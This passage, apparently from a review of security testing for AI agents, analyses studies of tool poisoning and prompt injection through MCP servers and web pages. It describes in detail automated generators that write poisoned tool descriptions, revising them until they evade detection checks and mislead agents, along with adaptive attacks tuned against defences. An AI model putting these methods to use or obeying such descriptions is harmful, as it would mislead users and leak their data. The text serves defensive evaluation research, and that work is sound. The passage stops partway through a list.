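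Timing mattered as much as the type of attack. One of the misleading descriptions worked 82% of the time if it appeared before any sensitive data had entered the conversation, 62% if it appeared afterwards, and 28% if it appeared just before the final step. A test that used only one of these timings would have missed this variation. One of the replacement attacks succeeded 100% of the time when the swap came before the agent started and 0% at three later points. That is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, in which a swap during the task but before the tool's first use succeeded 94% of the time.

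Shaikh and Montaruli's 3.8% for dynamic registration is no reason to consider that route safe. Their scenario described a tool appearing during a session, while Lee and colleagues' scripts actually changed the tools. The two studies also differ in protocol, models and the attacker's powers, so the gap between their results does not measure the effect of changing the tools rather than describing the change.

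### Do tests match the attacks in use?

Even if a test covers the possible routes well, testers still have to decide which ones deserve the most weight. Data on real attacks could help, though so far most of it comes from companies that sell security products.

Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026, including MCP servers, agent skills and ordinary packages. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that 22% of flagged MCP servers contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% contained code that runs on installation or import. For flagged agent skills, the figures were 26% and 0%, and 44% contained instructions to send data out.

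The 22% is a share of the servers that Ox had already flagged as suspicious, not of all servers. If Ox had flagged one server in a hundred, tool poisoning and prompt injection together would affect about one in 450. The figure also combines the two categories, so the share for poisoned tool metadata alone could be much lower.

Ox also found that 82% were malicious from the first version it observed. In the magazine's summary, this figure follows two about MCP servers, but it could refer to malicious components of every kind. Either way, it suggests that rug pulls are the less common route, and that in most cases a check at installation would have had something malicious to detect. However, the true share could be lower than 82%, because the first version Ox observed may not be the first one released. For example, a study that began in July would count a server that turned malicious in June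 as malicious from the start.

Other evidence suggests that researchers may have concentrated too much on tool descriptions. Help Net Security's article gives three named cases in which planted instructions manipulated an agent. The instructions were in a software library's documentation, a customer record and the metadata of a software image, all of which the agent fetched while working. None was in a tool's description, whereas 26 of Shaikh and Montaruli's 45 scenarios use the description field. However, a vendor chose the three cases, so they are weak evidence of how common each route is.

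Attackers also pursue goals that most tests don't measure. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of agent skills, used MCP-Scan to search a marketplace and confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand. Some stole data, which most of the test sets cover, but others installed malware. According to *package security problems for ai agents* (2026), the first malicious MCP server found in use was a package impersonating the email service Postmark. Impersonation determines whether a victim installs the server, but most success rates exclude that step because they are measured with the malicious server already connected.

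None of these sources breaks down real attacks by entry point, trigger, goal and timing together, so a tester can't use them to calculate a realistic average. If testers published a separate rate for each class of attack, with the number of scenarios behind it, a company could at least apply its own weights. A broker whose agent loads only servers it has reviewed and pinned could give rug pulls little weight and concentrate on poisoned results, while a developer who installs the latest version of everything should weight rug pulls more heavily than poisoned results.

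## How can poisoned tools be generated automatically for testing?

A company that wants a success rate for each attack route needs many poisoned tools that resemble the ones its own agent uses. MCPTox used a language model to fill in the details of three fixed patterns, but did not revise attacks that failed. AutoMalTool, a system built by He and colleagues, also automates the revision. It takes an ordinary MCP server package and produces a poisoned copy. The researchers first described it in September 2025, and a journal accepted an expanded version of the study in May 2026.

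As with hand-made attacks, the harm has to suit the tool and the poisoned package has to run. He et al. add that existing scanners for poisoned descriptions also make generation harder, because a developer learns little from test attacks that a scanner would have caught.

AutoMalTool changes only the description and leaves the program logic alone, so the package keeps working. A script analyses the package's source code to put the new text in the right place. *MalTool* (2026) describes a system that has a model write malicious program code, which makes it harder to keep the tools working. The system therefore needs a verifier to check that each tool works and differs in structure from the others. AutoMalTool doesn't check for variety, so a large batch of its tools could contain many near-copies.

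### From an honest tool to a poisoned one

The system works through nine steps:

1. A script extracts the tool's name, description and input schema from the package.
2. A language model proposes five realistic user requests for the tool.
3. For each request, a model considers two kinds of harm: calling the tool with wrong parameters and misreading its results. It drops combinations that cannot work, such as wrong parameters for a tool that takes none.
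4. A model works out a specific harm for each remaining combination and drafts a poisoned description.
5. A detection check, which is another call to a model, judges whether the draft looks like an attack and gives its reasons.
6. If the draft passes, a model plays the agent twice with the same request, once with the honest description and once with the poisoned one.
7. A judge model compares the two responses. It looks for a real difference that matches the intended harm and would mislead a user.
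8. If the draft fails either check, a model revises it using the reasons for the failure, and it returns to step 5. The system allows up to ten rounds.
9. If the draft passes both checks, the system builds the poisoned package.

The paired runs in step 6 are a useful control because an agent can pick a wrong parameter without any attacker, and a test with only the poisoned tool would count that mistake as a successful attack.

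In He and colleagues' worked example, which is close to the investor's case, the tool places share orders. The attack makes the agent enter wrong prices when the user specifies both a trigger price and a maximum price. The first draft failed the detection check. The second passed that check but no longer changed the simulated agent's behaviour, and the third passed both checks. Every new draft has to go through both checks because fixing one problem can cause the other.

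### Results on real agents

The researchers used three popular servers with a total of 53 tools. Five requests per tool made 265, and pairing each request with two kinds of harm gave 530 combinations. AutoMalTool kept 494 of these as "generation tasks". The researchers then tested a random sample of the finished tools on four widely used agents, the general assistant Claude Desktop and the coding agents Cline, Cursor and Windsurf. Running these agents with different model settings gave 12 target configurations.

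They report two rates:

generation success rate = poisoned tools that passed both checks / generation tasks

effective success rate = finished tools that caused the intended harm in a real agent / finished tools tested

| | Trading (Alpaca) | Messaging (WhatsApp) | Files (Filesystem) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 27 | 12 | 14 |
| Generation tasks | 247 | 117 | 130 |
| Generation success rate | 93.1% | 89.7% | 72.3% |
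| Effective success rate, wrong parameters | 58.8% | 60.6% | 18.8% |
| Effective success rate, misread results | 35.1% | 14.5% | 17.4% |
| Both stages combined | 44% | 34% | 13% |

The effective success rates in the table are averages over the 12 configurations, and the overall average is 34.2%. The first version of the study, which covered only Claude Desktop and Cline, reported 35.3%.

Multiplying the average rates for the two stages gives the approximate share of generation tasks that lead to a working attack:

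0.850 × 0.342 ≈ 0.29

This 29% slightly overestimates the rate for all generation tasks, because the second rate covers only requests that the agent could complete with the unpoisoned tool. The rate also varied widely between servers. A generation task for the trading server was more than three times as likely to produce a working attack as one for the file server.

Wrong-parameter attacks succeeded 46% of the time and misread-result attacks 22%. He and colleagues suggest that misreading is harder to cause because the agent has to finish the task and then present a false result convincingly. This explanation may be true for trading and messaging, but the two rates were almost equal on the file server.

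The results for individual models are less certain. The paper does not give the sample size, but several of the trading results, such as 14.2%, 57.1% and 71.4%, match one, four and five successes out of seven. If the 71.4% does come from seven tools, its 95% interval runs from 29% to 96%. The researchers call Claude Opus 4.1 the most robust model regardless of server or harm. It had the lowest average, 25%, but wrong-parameter attacks through the messaging server worked on it 66.7% of the time, more often than on seven of the other 11 configurations.

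Each finished tool cost about $0.03 in model fees and took about 200 seconds, usually with two rounds of revision. At those rates, the roughly 429 finished tools would have cost about $13 and taken a day to produce one after another. These figures exclude failed generation tasks, which could use all ten rounds, and testing the tools on real agents. Averaged over all servers and both harms, two scanners, MCP-Scan and Tencent's A.I.G, flagged about 9% and 17% of the tools. The headline figures of about 11% and 23% match the results for wrong-parameter attacks on the trading server.

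### Can the system judge its own attacks?

AutoMalTool relies on language models to propose requests, detect attacks and predict what an agent will do, so He and colleagues tested each of these parts on a small sample.

The proposed requests were mostly realistic. Claude Desktop and Cline both completed 28 of 30 with the intended tool.

In a test on 30 honest and 30 poisoned tools, the detection check classified 55 correctly (92%). A tool can leave the loop only after this check has classified it as harmless, so if the poisoned samples had been finished tools, the check should have missed nearly all of them and scored about 50%. The samples were therefore presumably early drafts or came from elsewhere, and the 92% accuracy does not apply to the tools that AutoMalTool delivers.

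In the last test, the researchers compared simulated outcomes with those of real agents, again using 30 honest and 30 poisoned tools. The outcomes matched in 53 of 60 cases, or 88%, with a 95% interval of about 78% to 94%.

The 88% agreement is hard to reconcile with the main results. Every finished tool had already succeeded in the simulation, so if the simulation were right about 88% of them, about 88% should work on real agents, but only about a third did. Honest tools may have raised the agreement, since it is easy to predict that they will do no harm. But even if all 30 honest tools matched, at least 23 of the 30 poisoned ones (77%) must have matched too. The agents in this check ran newer models, which might explain the gap, but a separate re-test on those models succeeded at most half the time. Other possible explanations are that the poisoned samples included drafts that failed in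 the simulation, or that looser similarities counted as matches, but the paper doesn't say whether either happened.

The way the simulation works may explain why so many attacks fail on real agents. A model receives the request and one tool's metadata, then writes out how it would use the tool and present the results. As described, the tool never runs, so any result the simulated agent misreads is invented. The choice of model seems to matter less. DeepSeek V3.1 simulated the agent, but when the same model ran inside Cline, the attacks worked only 35% of the time, about the same as the overall average.

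The main success rate is still meaningful because He and colleagues measured it on real agents, not in the simulation. But they don't explain how they decided whether an attack on those agents had worked. This matters most for misread results, where someone has to judge whether the agent's answer is misleading.

### What AutoMalTool leaves untested

The 494 generation tasks come from only three servers, which had effective success rates of 47%, 38% and 18%. If these were a random sample of all MCP servers, the standard error of the average would be about 8 percentage points, and with so few servers the 95% interval would run from zero to about 71%. More requests for the same 53 tools would barely narrow the interval. However, the researchers chose popular servers that handle money, messages and files, so the sample is not random.

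During testing, each agent had only one server connected at a time. This kept other tools from interfering with the results, but it also meant the tests could not cover tool shadowing, such as the currency converter tampering with the broker's orders.

The system also writes each attack for one request and tests it with that same request. But an attacker who publishes a server does not know exactly what its users will ask. A description that works on the expected request might fail on a differently worded one, and the reported rates don't show how often that happens.

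The two kinds of harm are broader than they might seem. For example, passing the wrong parameter to a file tool can be enough to steal a file. When He and colleagues attempted unauthorised access and data theft in this way, 60.9% of the attacks worked, though they do not say how many they tried.

They left out attacks on tool selection, which make an agent choose the attacker's tool over a legitimate one, because success depends on which other tools are present. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) addresses this problem with an attacker who collects public tools, builds a substitute agent, and refines a description offline until that agent tends to choose the malicious tool. *MCP-ITP* automates implicit poisoning.

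### Learning from what the agent did

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A2M*, describe a generator that covers tool selection and learns from complete runs of an agent. It creates a new tool for a given user task and tries to maximise

P(the agent calls the tool) × E(attack score, given that it calls the tool)

The search handles these two factors in turn. First, a model writes 20 candidate names and descriptions, and the agent does the task three times with each. The search drops candidates that the agent never calls. Three runs give only a rough estimate, so a candidate that the agent would choose 30% of the time still has a 34% chance (0.7³) of being dropped. The second stage writes the results the tool will return. One model reads the record of each run to find where the agent departed from the attacker's plan, and another revises the tool. By the definitions used here, the first stage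 is tool poisoning and the second is indirect prompt injection through tool results.

Reading the run records seems to help. On GLM-4.6, the model used to develop the attacks, A2M succeeded 74.4% of the time on average. A genetic algorithm with the same budget, which also used a language model to edit the tools but had access only to their scores, succeeded 21.7% of the time. The two methods differ in other ways too. In a smaller experiment with 18 tasks, Li and colleagues tested attacks meant to waste the agent's computing budget, removing one part of A2M at a time. The full system raised computing use to 29 times the normal level. Removing the revisions based on run records cut this to 11 times, but so did merging the two stages.

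The attacks worked much less well on four other models, to which the researchers transferred them unchanged:

| Model | Agent called the tool | Stole a key | Changed a configuration file | Derailed the task | Tasks failed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 (used for development) | 93.6% | 65.9% | 64.3% | 92.9% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 69.5% | 35.1% | 28.9% | 56.1% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 67.4% | 18.9% | 23.7% | 48.8% | 34.3% |
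| Kimi-K2-0905 | 46.5% | 10.8% | 10.5% | 39.0% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.0% | 24.3% |

The average success rate on these four models was 24.5%. GPT-5 called the malicious tool in most runs but never handed over the key or changed the file. If the test had measured only tool selection, GPT-5 would have appeared about as vulnerable as DeepSeek-V3.1.

Even 24.5% may be too high, because it counts cases where the attack "derailed" the agent, meaning it made the agent fail its original task. Agents often fail without an attack, and GPT-5 and Kimi-K2 did so more often than they were judged to be derailed. A judge model decided whether the malicious tool caused each failure, and Li and colleagues don't report comparing its decisions with human judgments. If derailments are excluded, the attack's average success rate across the four models falls to 16%.

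Some other details are inconsistent. According to the main results, GLM-4.6 called the malicious tool in every derailment run, but the failure analysis attributes 43.8% of the failed derailments to the agent not calling it. The formulas are also inconsistent about whether the malicious tool was added to the honest tools or replaced one of them. Replacing one would remove a competitor and make it easier for the malicious tool to be selected.

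Like AutoMalTool, A2M mostly tests each attack on the task for which it was written. In one further check, Li and colleagues developed tool names and descriptions on ten tasks and tried them on 50 similar requests. The five models called the tool between 74% and 90% of the time, so the names and descriptions still attracted calls when the requests were worded differently. This check did not cover what happened after the call.

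Learning from full runs is expensive, at about $3.12 for each combination of task and attacker goal, roughly 100 times the cost of a tool from AutoMalTool. A company testing its own agent may find the extra cost worthwhile, because it can develop attacks on the system it wants to assess. Because of A2M's low transfer rates, researchers surveying many agents would have to repeat the search for each one or accept weaker attacks.

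### Four goals for an automated tester

AutoMalTool and A2M are mainly ways of writing attacks. Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026), in *MUZZLE*, set out what a complete testing system should do. Their system tests web agents, which operate a browser for the user, and it hides instructions in page content such as forum replies instead of tool metadata. They set four goals:

- **Automation.** A person should need to specify only the agent, an ordinary task, any logins and the harms to attempt.
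- **Generality across agents and models.** The system should work however the developers built the agent.
- **Independence from the application.** Testing a new website should not require custom code or handwritten attacks.
- **Reproducibility.** The attacks should run in a closed environment that records everything and can return to its starting state.

AutoMalTool does well on the first and third goals, since it generates the requests itself and needs only a server package as input. Its main weakness is reproducibility, because it tests commercial products. By the time He and colleagues revised their paper, Anthropic had replaced all the Claude models they had first tested in Claude Desktop, and Cursor's "Auto" and "Premium" settings do not identify a model. A2M uses a public set of tasks, but Li and colleagues tried it with only one agent design, so it has not been shown to work with others.

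MUZZLE is reproducible because it runs on a simulated web whose sites the researchers can reset between runs. It also records the messages between the agent and its model, which makes failed attacks easier to diagnose. The system rewrites the attacker's text if it reached the model but had no effect, and moves it elsewhere if it never reached the model. AutoMalTool's simulation cannot distinguish these two failures because it always shows the model the poisoned description. The distinction matters for hosts that load tool descriptions only after a search, since the model may never see the poisoned one.

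A judge model decides whether each attack succeeded, but the operator can add a direct check, such as whether a deleted repository is gone. Syros and colleagues also had a person confirm every full success. They report 44 distinct attacks, but that figure counts every successful run in their tables, out of 100 runs. The runs covered 11 combinations of website and attacker goal, so many of the 44 achieve the same thing on the same site. A tester who counts this way will seem to find more weaknesses just by running the system longer.

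Resetting and recording take time. One successful search on the simulated forum took about 15 minutes, more than a third of it spent preparing the environment.

### Who should have the generator?

A program that writes poisoned tools for testing can also write them for real attacks. He et al. therefore share AutoMalTool's code only with verified researchers and institutions that ask for it, and they did not upload any poisoned packages to public repositories. The restriction makes misuse less convenient, but their article prints most of the instructions given to the models, so a skilled reader could probably rebuild much of the system.

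Shaikh and Montaruli, by contrast, published mcpvenom, the program they used for their measurements, along with all 45 attack scenarios. The scenarios contain made-up secrets and send data only to addresses the researchers control, and the researchers informed the affected vendors before publication. Most of the techniques had appeared in earlier work, so publishing a fixed list gives an attacker little that is new. A generator, however, can produce new attacks for any tool at a few cents each.

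But a public list of attacks becomes less useful as a test over time, because developers can train a model on those attacks and it may then score well without resisting others. Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that some models in their study may have benefited from seeing similar attacks in training. A private generator can keep producing attacks that no model has seen.

Secrecy also hinders research, because outsiders cannot easily find out why AutoMalTool's simulation appeared to match real agents 88% of the time when only a third of its finished attacks worked on those agents. Publishing the 494 generation tasks, the outcome of each run and the rules for judging success could help, and would not require releasing the generator.

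Restricting one generator also does little if similar ones are public. Li and colleagues released A2M's code, and Syros and colleagues put MUZZLE in a permanent public archive. The MUZZLE team argued that web agents are spreading so quickly that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the risks. They reported their attacks to the developers of the two agents they tested, but neither had replied by 16 June 2026.

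## Do fixed attacks overstate how well agents resist?

An agent that scores well on a published set of attacks may resist tool poisoning in general, or it may resist only the attacks in that set. The second explanation becomes more likely as the set ages, because the training data of newer models may include those attacks. The attacks' writers also tested them on the models available at the time, not on the system a company wants to test now.

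*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how much fixed attacks can overstate an agent's resistance. CAISI tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known attacks far better than the previous version. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for this model using some of the user tasks in one of AgentDojo's four environments. On the remaining tasks in that environment, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments. AgentDojo puts its attacks in tool results, so these percentages don't apply to tool descriptions, but a test set for descriptions can go out of date in the same way.

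Unlike the old attacks, the new ones were unfamiliar to the model, and the red teamers had written them for it. The experiment cannot show which difference mattered more.

Attacks also carry over unevenly between models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. They succeeded against every model at least once. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold. Test cases developed on less resistant models in 2025 are therefore weak evidence about a more resistant model in 2026.

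### What the attacker may spend

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to how the target or its defences behave. Its success rate depends on the attack budget, which has several parts:

- the number of tries the attacker gets against the real target;
- the number of drafts the attacker can test beforehand, on the target or on a stand-in;
- money and time;
- what the attacker knows about the model, the defence and the user's likely requests.

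An attacker who publishes a poisoned currency converter gets many tries with almost no extra effort, because the tool's description can be in the agent's context for every request from everyone who installed the server. But the attacker learns little from the failures, since an agent that ignores the text usually sends nothing back. The attacker would have to develop the description on a private copy of the agent. A tester should therefore report the queries used to develop the attack separately from the tries on the target.

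Searching for attacks can also overstate their success rate. Suppose an attacker writes ten descriptions that each work 10% of the time and tests each one once. There is a 65% chance that at least one works in its test, but that description will still fail nine times in ten in later runs. The success rate has to be measured in new runs after the search ends, preferably with user requests that the search didn't use.

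### The same 548 cases, before and after a search

In January 2026, *MCP-ITP* tested an automated search on the implicit function hijacking cases from MCPTox. In each case, the attacker wants the agent to call a particular legitimate tool that the user did not ask for. One model proposes descriptions for the poisoned tool, and a stand-in agent tries them on sample user requests. The search looks for the text *S* that maximises

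(1/*m*) Σ 1[*E*(*q_i*, *T* ∪ {*t_S*}) = *g*]

where the sum runs over *m* sample requests *q_i*. *T* is the set of honest tools, *t_S* is the poisoned tool with text *S* in its description, *E* gives the tool that the stand-in agent calls, and *g* is the tool the attacker wants it to call. The bracket counts 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The whole expression is the share of sample requests on which the agent calls the attacker's chosen tool. The working score also gives half a point if the agent calls the poisoned tool itself, and deducts points if a detection check flags the text.

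The budget was small, with three rounds of five candidates by default. The stand-in agent ran on Qwen3-32b, so the search got no feedback from most of the models on which the researchers later measured success. They compared the resulting descriptions with MCPTox's own, using the same servers and requests, in 12 model settings. Five of them show how much the effect varied:

| Model | Attack succeeded | Model ignored the poisoned text | Model called some other tool or refused |
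|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44.8% → 78.4% | 38.0% → 14.8% | 0.6% → 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32b, reasoning on | 45.1% → 69.9% | 46.3% → 26.2% | 0.9% → 0.3% |
| Qwen3-32b, reasoning off | 9.5% → 28.8% | 71.5% → 48.9% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.0% → 47.6% | 40.8% → 5.5% | 2.2% → 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.0% → 66.7% | 12.3% → 5.8% | 9.7% → 18.8% |

In the remaining runs, the model called the poisoned tool itself. Across all 12 settings, the average success rate rose from 36.5% to 53.4%. Without GPT-3.5-turbo, whose baseline conflicts with the rate MCPTox reported, the average gain is 15 percentage points instead of 17.

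With about 548 cases and one run per setting, the gains for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are too small to distinguish from chance. But the search clearly affected Gemini, which almost stopped ignoring the poisoned text, though it mostly didn't do what the attacker wanted. A search run against Gemini itself might have turned some of those runs into successes, so an adaptive attacker might do better than 47.6%.

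The gain from tuning an attack on the target itself is less clear. Success on Qwen3-32b, the stand-in, rose by 24.8 points with reasoning on and 19.3 points with it off, while the other four Qwen3 settings gained 11 points on average. But with o1-mini as the stand-in, success on o1-mini rose only from 82.9% to 84.6%, and the average over all 12 settings fell to about 47%. The researchers suggest that a more capable stand-in follows mediocre drafts, which makes the search stop too early. If so, testers should not choose a stand-in that is too easy to fool.

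The descriptions found by the search worked better, but the comparison does not show that revision was the reason. On one server, success rose with the number of rounds for the models the researchers plotted, which suggests that feedback helped. But they did not compare the search with an equal number of unrevised candidates, so picking the best of 15 drafts could account for part of the gain.

### Tuning an attack against a defence

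A defence can also look better than it is if testers use only attacks that weren't designed to get past it. In *MCP-ITP*, the stand-in agent had no defence beyond the model itself. *APEX* (2026) instead tuned attacks on defended agents. The paper introduces a defence that turns the user's request into a fixed list of permitted actions, then checks each action the agent proposes against that list. To compare it with other defences, the researchers adapted the *MCP-ITP* search and ran it separately against each defence, using feedback from the defended agent. They then replayed each resulting description, unchanged, against the defence it was made for.

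The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model. The search allowed up to two rounds of five candidates for the 455 MCPTox cases and one round of three for the 212 cases from MCP Security Bench:

| Test set | Defence | Original attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCPTox | None | 31.9% | 53.8% |
| MCPTox | MCPGuard | 0.2% | 7.9% |
| MCPTox | ClawGuard | 15.6% | 39.6% |
| MCPTox | APEX | 0.0% | 0.0% |
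| MCP Security Bench | None | 37.7% | 46.7% |
| MCP Security Bench | MCPGuard | 18.9% | 42.9% |
| MCP Security Bench | StackOne Defender | 23.1% | 12.3% |
| MCP Security Bench | APEX | 0.0% | 0.0% |

MCPGuard, which scans tool metadata before the agent sees it, let through one of the 455 original MCPTox attacks and 36 of the adaptive ones. On MCP Security Bench, it halved the success rate of the original attacks but made little difference to the adaptive ones. A company that chose MCPGuard for its results on the original attacks would have got far less protection against adaptive ones than it expected.

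The original attacks succeeded against StackOne Defender 23.1% of the time, and the adaptive attacks only 12.3%. The researchers say the defence became more cautious and blocked legitimate work too, and the share of user tasks the agent completed did fall from 78% to 32%. But without any defence, that share fell from 82% to 30%, so the adaptive attacks themselves could account for the drop. An attacker who has both versions will use the one that works better, so the success rate of adaptive attacks against StackOne should count as at least 23.1%. The lower figure shows that the search for stronger attacks failed.

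None of the adaptive attacks got past APEX in 455 cases, so the true success rate for attacks from this search could still be as high as 0.8%. The search was also short and kept the attacker's goals fixed. APEX cannot stop harm that stays within what the user authorised. In another of the paper's tests, one attack out of 180 succeeded. It made an agent slant an economic report using only actions the user had permitted. An attacker who understood the defence would look for goals of that kind, and a search that only rewrites descriptions cannot find them.

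The paper also leaves out attacks on AgentDojo because adapting them hardly improved on the originals, so the increases it reports probably overstate the typical gain.

### Reusing what a search has found

Repeating the search for attacks on every new model or agent takes substantial resources, so it would help if findings from one applied to others. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Agent Hacks Agents*, using two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each running on three models. Their attacks arrive through user messages, tool responses, files and web pages, so the success rates are not rates for tool poisoning.

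Their system attacks an agent repeatedly and records a possible explanation for each attack that worked. Before each attack, it must state an explanation and an observation that would refute that explanation. For example, the explanation might be that the agent accepts a claim of ownership without checking it, and seeing the agent check the claim would count against this. The system keeps explanations that at least three runs have confirmed. The researchers then froze the collection of explanations and allowed one attack on each new case, with no retries or feedback.

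These single attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best of five other search methods. Part of the lead came from a stronger model. Mao and colleagues' system used Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while the other methods used Qwen-3.7-Max to write their attacks. In a smaller comparison where their system also used Qwen-3.7-Max, it tied with the best other method on one of three test sets and beat it on the other two.

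The paper also provides evidence in favour of fixed attacks. Replaying the attacks that came with the three test sets succeeded 37.0% of the time on average, beating all five search methods other than Mao and colleagues' own. On one test set, the published attacks slightly outperformed that method too. The people who wrote the published attacks presumably had the individual cases in mind, whereas the search methods had to handle new cases in one attempt.

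Explanations transferred more predictably between models and between coding agents than between test sets. On one test set, explanations found on one model were 88% as successful as those found on the target model. Moving explanations between Claude Code and Codex lowered the success rate by 6 points in one direction and 9 in the other. Explanations from one test set worked 53.7% of the time on a second but only 7.7% on a third.

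Success during the search poorly predicted success on new cases. Every ten rounds, one component of the system checks the collected explanations for gaps and for attacks that merely exploit the scoring. In one setting, removing this component lowered the success rate by only 1.5 points during the search, from 74.0% to 72.5%, but by 17.8 points on new cases. A red-teaming report that gives only the success rate during the search could miss a difference that large.

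### Fifty tries at 1.5%

An attacker can repeat an attack without revising it. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Shaikh and Montaruli's attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent tries is 1 − 0.985^50, or 53%.

However, repeated tries of the same attack are rarely independent. When Shaikh and Montaruli ran their full test set twice, 93.5% of the verdicts matched. If every attack on a given model had the same chance of success and the runs were independent, about 30% of the verdicts would have differed instead of 6.5%. Most attacks therefore either nearly always work on a given system or nearly always fail. If half of the changed verdicts went from failure to success, the second run raised the share of attacks that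 had worked at least once from 22.9% to about 26%, compared with about 38% had the runs been independent.

When attacks differ in strength, the formula for repeating each of them *k* times becomes

1 − average of (1 − *p_i*)^*k*

where *p_i* is the success rate of attack *i*. Take an extreme case in which 3% of attacks work half the time and the rest never work. The average is still 1.5%. Repeating one randomly chosen attack 50 times succeeds only about 3% of the time, because the attacker has probably picked one that never works. Trying 50 different attacks once each succeeds 53% of the time. An attacker with 50 tries should therefore vary the attack, and so should a tester who wants to know what those tries are worth.

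Several published tests have measured repeated attempts. Most of the figures come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports in which a developer describes its tests of a new model. They concern prompt injection in general, not poisoned tool descriptions. The last column shows what the first formula would predict from the single-try rate:

| Target | One try | Tries | Measured | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
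| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five attacker goals | 57% | 25 | 80% | over 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

The first row is from CAISI, which repeated the same attacks. The Opus 4.5 figures are from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 figures are from VentureBeat, and the GPT-5.6 Sol figures are from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

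All the measured rates are far above the single-try rates but below the prediction that assumes independent tries. For Opus 4.5, that prediction is nearly right after ten tries and much too high after a hundred, as we would expect if attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and hardly ever in others. Revising the attack between tries could raise the rate, since an attacker who learns from each failure may do better on the tenth try than on the first. A rate "within 15 tries" is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports whether the attacker repeated, varied or revised the attack.

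Some systems still resist attacks well. In the same benchmark that produced GPT-5.6 Sol's 20.0% rate, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded only 2.0% of the time within 15 tries, according to Schneier. That is lower than Sol's rate for a single try. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports 5.5% for Opus 5's predecessor, Opus 4.8, and no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic published these results about its own model and a competitor's, so an independent repeat would be useful. Still, they suggest that low success rates don't come only from old test cases.

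The success rate depends on the setting as well as the number of tries. When Opus 4.6 operated a screen, 78.6% of attacks succeeded within 200 tries, but in a restricted coding environment all 200 attempts failed. A run of failures like this puts an upper limit on the success rate only for similar attacks. Willison (2026) makes this point about an assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts, arguing that its record doesn't guarantee it would withstand someone with a more sophisticated approach.

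### Two results that seem to conflict

Two 2026 studies appear to disagree about how well Claude resists tool poisoning. In July, Shaikh and Montaruli's fixed attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time on each of the three newest Claude models they tested. But attacks from AutoMalTool, a poisoned-tool generator by He and colleagues, succeeded 27% to 47% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 when they re-tested it. Adaptation could explain the gap, but these results alone don't show that it does.

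The purpose of the re-test was to find out whether AutoMalTool depends on the model that plays the agent while it develops an attack. He and colleagues generated new attacks with three different models in that role. They then picked 30 of the finished poisoned servers, ten from each original server, and tried them on real agents:

| Model in the simulated agent | Success on Claude Desktop with Sonnet 4.6 | Success on Claude Desktop with Opus 4.6 | Success on Cline with DeepSeek V3.2 | Success on Cline with GPT-4.1 |
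|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.3% | 26.7% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 43.3% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 53.3% |

The choice of simulated agent made little difference. Each percentage matches a whole number of successes out of 30. On that basis, the lowest result, 8 out of 30, has a 95% interval of 12% to 46%, which overlaps with the interval of 28% to 66% for the highest Claude result, 14 out of 30. The attacks were still unreliable when the simulation used the target's own model. All the attacks in the middle row had worked on a simulated agent running Sonnet 4.6, but fewer than half worked on Claude Desktop running the same model.

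The two studies differ in too many ways to show what adaptation contributes:

- They share no Claude models. Shaikh and Montaruli did not test Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6.
- He and colleagues' attacks make an agent enter wrong values or misread a result, while Shaikh and Montaruli mostly tried to steal a planted secret. A model may recognise a request to send a password file to a stranger more easily than a wrong price in a share order.
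- Shaikh and Montaruli searched tool calls and server logs for evidence of an attack. He and colleagues do not explain how they judged success on the real agents.
- He and colleagues tested only attacks that had already worked in simulation, whereas Shaikh and Montaruli counted every scenario, including those that never worked on any model.

AutoMalTool's attacks were also only partly adaptive, since the system revised them on simulated agents and got no feedback from Claude Desktop.

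One comparison uses the same model for both fixed and adaptive attacks. VentureBeat, citing the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with Anthropic's safeguards on. Shaikh and Montaruli's fixed attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time on that model. The adaptive attacker's rate without safeguards is nearly five times as high, as one would expect if adaptation helps. But the attacks, the agent's software and the success checks all differed, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of adaptation either.

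A suitable experiment would keep the model version, framework, tools, user requests, attacker goals and success check the same, and change only where the poisoned descriptions come from. It would need four kinds:

1. published descriptions;
2. new descriptions of the same type, written without feedback from any agent;
3. descriptions revised on a stand-in agent;
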